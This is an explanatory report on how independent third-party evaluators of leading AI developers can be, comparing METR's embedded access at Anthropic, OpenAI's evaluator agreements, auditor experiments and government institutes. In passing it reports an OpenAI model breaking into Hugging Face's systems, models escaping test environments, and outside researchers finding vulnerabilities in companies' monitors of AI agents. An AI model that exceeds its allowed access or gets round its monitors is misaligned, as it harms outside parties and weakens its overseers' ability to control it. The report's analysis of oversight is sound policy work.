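Measuring whether a standard reduces rare harms requires a large study. Suppose that each year 1% of systems have a serious incident without the standard, but only 0.5% do with it. Researchers would need to follow about 4,700 systems in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual statistical test. There are far too few leading AI models for such a study, and nobody would want to wait until enough catastrophes had happened to compare. For those models, researchers will have to study near misses, such as a model escaping its test environment, and test whether safeguards withstand attacks by outside experts.

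### A checklist

Reviewers should not combine the results into a single score, because a good result on one question, such as a balanced committee, does not make up for a bad result on another, such as a test that misses dangerous systems. If companies controlled the process, reviewers should examine the text and its effects more carefully, but they should not reject the standard for that reason alone. If secrecy prevents reviewers from answering a question, they should record it as unanswered rather than as a pass.

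| Question | Evidence that would improve the verdict | Evidence that would worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| **Who controlled the process?** | | |
| Who voted, and who paid them? | A public list in which no interest category has more than a third of the votes | Companies and consultants they pay hold most of the votes |
| Who chaired and edited? | People with no stake in the result | Employees of companies that the standard binds, with no independent review |
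| What happened to objections? | Published answers that address them | Objectors who left or lost without getting an answer |
| **Whose wishes does the text carry?** | | |
| Where did the wording come from? | Similar overlap with submissions from all sides, after removing legal phrases | Long passages that appeared first in a company's submission, with no acknowledgement |
| Why did important clauses change? | Dated drafts that give sound technical reasons | A clause weakened after a company's request, with no other reason on record |
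| **Is the standard any good?** | | |
| Does it cover the law? | A binding clause for every duty | Gaps, or recommendations in place of requirements |
| Did it change what companies do? | Companies had to fix practices that caused harm | Companies already complied, and known harms continued |
| Who sets the thresholds? | A public authority, or a company whose choice an authority can reject | A company that can loosen them without approval |
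| Can outsiders repeat the tests? | Two laboratories reach the same verdict independently | They disagree, or rely on data that only the company can check |
| Does compliance reduce harm? | Lower incident rates in similar systems with similar use | No difference in a study large enough to detect one |

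## Who can check developers' claims without depending on them?

Testing a leading AI model thoroughly usually requires its developer's cooperation. The developer owns the model, its training data and the records of past tests, and can normally refuse to show them to anyone. Third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models or check safety claims, can depend on a developer for:

- payment, including free computing power
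- access to models, records and staff
- permission to publish what they find
- scope, meaning which questions they may investigate
- future jobs, contracts or investment

A university researcher who tests a public chatbot on her own budget has almost none of these ties. But she cannot examine unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. Evaluators who work inside the companies can see much more, but the companies largely set the terms of their access.

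### METR's team at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

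Anthropic argues it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions, with as much evidence as they can share. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. One is the consultancy Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Anthropic's models. Accenture is too large to depend on that business, but it has a conflict of interest because bad news about the models could hurt its sales.

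Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes one example of this kind of access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, staffing and computing power. METR took no payment, but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

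Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

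Anthropic had a broad right to redact any non-public information. The assessment began two months before the October announcement, so the terms may have been different. Even if every redaction was justified, the public had to trust METR's judgement on the points where it most needed evidence.

METR's access still produced information that outsiders could not have found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less certain and called an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was technically correct for that indicator, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

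The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety rules include an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

METR had criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026, it wrote that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey of a small sample of staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. An evaluator afraid to upset Anthropic would probably not have published this review.

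### How the relationship can soften a report

Smaller criticisms may be easier to drop, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and none had the right to approve the public report. But METR let any participant withdraw silently before it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked what METR found.

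METR also acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't very relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might drop any weak claim, flattering or not. But if METR drops weak claims more readily when they are unflattering, its report will be somewhat too favorable to the company, even if every sentence in it is true.

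The terms vary between assessments. When METR examined Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model before its release, it worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR 2026). Both the September summary of Mythos 5.1 and the November assessment were unpaid, so the lack of a fee is little evidence of who controlled the wording.

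In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges suggests that METR might have to step aside under the rules that apply to accountants.

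The last of Gyges' three objections is the strongest. A bank cannot remove its examiners when it dislikes their findings, because the law gives them a right to be there. Anthropic opened its offices voluntarily and could withdraw that access, although doing so after a critical report would embarrass the company.

Embedding inspectors in a company can also weaken oversight that has legal force, because people who share an office with the company's staff every day may come to see problems as the staff do. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its bank examiners had often been too deferential to the banks they supervised.

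METR does not depend on developers for most of its money. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Large donors can influence which questions an evaluator studies, as they can with Epoch AI, but a developer cannot cut the money they give.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November 2026. Sam Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements did not do so. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four, agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares Transluce's terms, as described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with METR's position at Anthropic.

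| Dependency | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None for the autumn assessment, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models and selected records for six weeks |
| Permission to publish | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and it cannot publish results on internal-only models |
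| Scope | Assessments of the risks of Anthropic's models | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Future ties | Evaluators should hold no shares; some METR staff have friends at AI companies | OpenAI screens staff for conflicts; both sides intend a larger assessment in 2027 |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. If Transluce found that an unreleased model tended to attack other companies' systems, as the model behind the Hugging Face breach did, it could not tell the public. It would have to rely on the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report.

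Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will then publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so OpenAI will have to explain itself if it refuses an important request.

Apollo Research is a company that studies whether models deceive their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

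Apollo's rule on interviews is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects against rumours and misunderstandings. But an employee may be the only witness to a broken safety promise, and OpenAI would then decide whether the public could read the account. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

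METR's first planned assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI chose that run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. An evaluator could do excellent work under such terms and still miss a problem in a smaller run it wasn't asked to examine.

The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of AI models. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. According to Mowshowitz, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may help OpenAI find faults that nobody else could, but a firm that might sell itself to the company it examines has a conflict of interest.

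OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods, which are waiting times between working for one side and the other. OpenAI can also request delays in publication. A delay can give the company time to fix a security hole before criminals read about it, but a long one could hold back a warning until after the model it concerns is released.

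These agreements make OpenAI easier to check than before, and OpenAI had no legal duty to sign them. Anthropic's terms give its evaluator, METR, more freedom, mainly because METR has broader access. The two companies' publication terms are more alike than their announcements suggest, since both companies can remove the evidence behind a finding and both let evaluators disclose the removal.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

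The best evidence on auditor independence comes from audits of factory pollution. Since the 1990s, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. With the regulator's help, they randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of similar size. One group kept the old system for two years. For the other, the economists made several changes together:

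- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same emissions again to see whether the auditors' readings were accurate.
- In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors knew what result their clients needed.

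Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Emissions from factories in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator had accurate reports.

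The experiment tested random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. It does show that checkers who depend on their clients can report what those clients want, and that a government can change this without replacing the checkers.

The size of the effect probably does not transfer to AI. Gujarat's auditors measured quantities with agreed units and legal limits, so an engineer could prove a reading false. Two competent AI evaluators who use different prompts can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Nothing suggests that METR or Apollo invents results, as some of Gujarat's auditors apparently did. The more likely problems are the ones METR describes, such as leaving out an unflattering claim.

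Random assignment also requires many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had them, but only a few organisations can examine the most powerful AI models, and most of those already work with several developers. Paying auditors centrally would also help less than it did in Gujarat, because METR and Transluce already refuse fees and depend on developers mainly for access.

Repeat checks look more promising. If a public body randomly re-tested 10% of evaluators' results, an evaluator who secretly improved 20 results for a client would have an 88% chance of having at least one of them re-tested (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). The laboratory repeating a test would need the same access as the first, and the developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model, but a law could solve these practical problems.

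### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is an important advance on the voluntary agreements, under which a developer can avoid outside checks by not inviting anyone.

Whether such an audit is independent in practice depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays and who decides whether the auditor is qualified. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire its own auditor. If audits in Illinois work the same way, developers will choose and pay their auditors, two of the arrangements that went wrong in Gujarat. Every auditor would know that a developer could replace a strict auditor with a more agreeable one the following year.

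American company accounts show how a law can limit this danger while clients still pay. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in the previous year and another $27 million from other work for it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which:

- barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit
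- gave the choice of auditor to board members who are independent of management
- made the lead audit partner hand over to someone else after five years
- required a year's wait before a member of the audit team could oversee the audited company's finances
- created a public board to register and inspect auditors

Illinois could adopt similar rules for AI. Under the consulting ban, a firm that builds products with a developer's models could not also audit that developer. But a public board would have trouble judging whether AI auditors are qualified, because nobody has settled what a competent AI audit involves.

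An audit that checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework can also be no stricter than that framework.

### Private checkers with a government licence

Some proposals, such as Dean Ball's voluntary scheme, would have the government license private organisations to oversee developers. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum level of harm, and make developers buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete to find the best methods. Clark has a conflict of interest because Anthropic would be one of the regulators' customers, though the scheme would add to the company's obligations.

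The compulsory version is a stronger check because a developer with poor safety practices could not opt out. In both versions, however, developers choose and pay their checker. The government would need officials who understand the work well enough to notice a lenient checker and revoke its licence.

Credit rating agencies show what can happen if the officials fail. The US government officially recognized a few agencies, including Moody's, and many investors had to rely on their ratings. The banks that created mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of that failure, but a bank that disliked one agency's rating could also take its business to another.

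A licensing scheme could follow Gujarat's example instead. Developers would pay a levy into a public fund, and the licensing authority would assign the checkers. This would give up some of the competition that Ball, Hadfield and Clark want, because a checker could no longer win customers with better methods. The authority could still encourage better methods by assigning more work to the checkers whose results held up best when others repeated their tests.

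Anthropic's leaked federal bill let evaluators certify themselves, so it would have done little to keep them independent of developers. Without an outside authority to certify evaluators, a new firm could win business by promising easy audits.

### Government institutes

Governments have also set up their own testing bodies. They do not need developers' money, but most of them still need developers' permission.

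The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests models for dangers, such as whether they can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading developers had not given it access to new models before release, months after publicly promising to cooperate. The institute has since tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

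The UK government also wants AI companies to invest and to improve public services. On the day it renamed the institute, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in government. There is no evidence that this affected any test, but ministers who need a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid a public quarrel with it.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before and after release. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute and changed its duties. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new duties included guarding against burdensome foreign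 regulation of American technology.

Testing American models and defending American companies abroad can conflict when one body must do both. The body may still test well, since officials who worry about national security have good reason to want accurate results. But a new administration can change its priorities, budget or director. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall was expected to become the body's next director.

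The European Commission has stronger powers than either institute. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It can use this power when a company's documents are not enough to establish whether the company is complying, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can fine a developer that refuses, so the developer cannot decide whether the check takes place or what it covers.

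Legal powers do not give regulators expertise. According to its home page, METR works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission. Governments therefore rely on some of the same people as the companies do. If METR lost its access to developers, the regulators it advises could lose some of their knowledge too.

The International AI Safety Report summarises published research for governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Reviewers from AI companies and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. In contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line.

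This rule protects the writers from pressure by governments and companies, although the UK institute supplies the report's secretariat. But the writers do not test unreleased models or inspect companies' records, so on many questions about the newest models they have to rely on what developers and evaluators choose to publish.

### What independence costs

Complete independence can make a check less informative. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the danger arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models. For example, outsiders would have to be inside the company to see whether its monitoring covers every model in use. Apollo benefits from wider demand for embedded evaluators, but its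 example is sound.

Embedded work has also found faults that companies had missed. METR's list of updates describes two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outside researchers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The researchers found new vulnerabilities at both companies, using tests they could not have run without access.

Skilled evaluators also often have ties to developers, because people learn how the most powerful models behave mainly by working with those models. Many of the best evaluators have worked for a developer or have friends who still do. The UK institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. A rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people most able to recognise a misleading test result.

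This argument supports access and experience, but not every kind of dependence. To inspect a developer's models, an evaluator does not need the developer to fund it, edit its report, choose its questions or offer its staff jobs. Governments could remove those ties and lose little information, as long as someone else paid for the work. A legal right of access would then remove the most serious dependency, which is the developer's power to end the relationship.

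Redactions can prevent harm. Publishing the details of a training method could help a careless competitor catch up, and publishing an unfixed security flaw could help criminals. But a company could also use either reason to hide something embarrassing. An official or a second evaluator with access to the full text could decide disputed cases, so the company would not judge its own request. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce provides some of this independence by letting Transluce appeal to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

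Evaluators disagree about what they should do with their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Five days earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' current claims are too vague to verify and do not cover all the important risks. She wants evaluators to investigate more freely and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then see which evaluators are competent, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

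Cotra's approach can be used to check evaluators whose ties to developers can't be fully removed. It would have worked poorly for METR's November assessment of Anthropic, because the company withheld most of the best evidence. Apollo's approach needs less disclosure, since an evaluator can report that a claim is false without publishing every record behind that finding. However, the developer decides which claims to make. A regulator could reduce that problem by specifying the claims itself, including some that the developer would rather not make.
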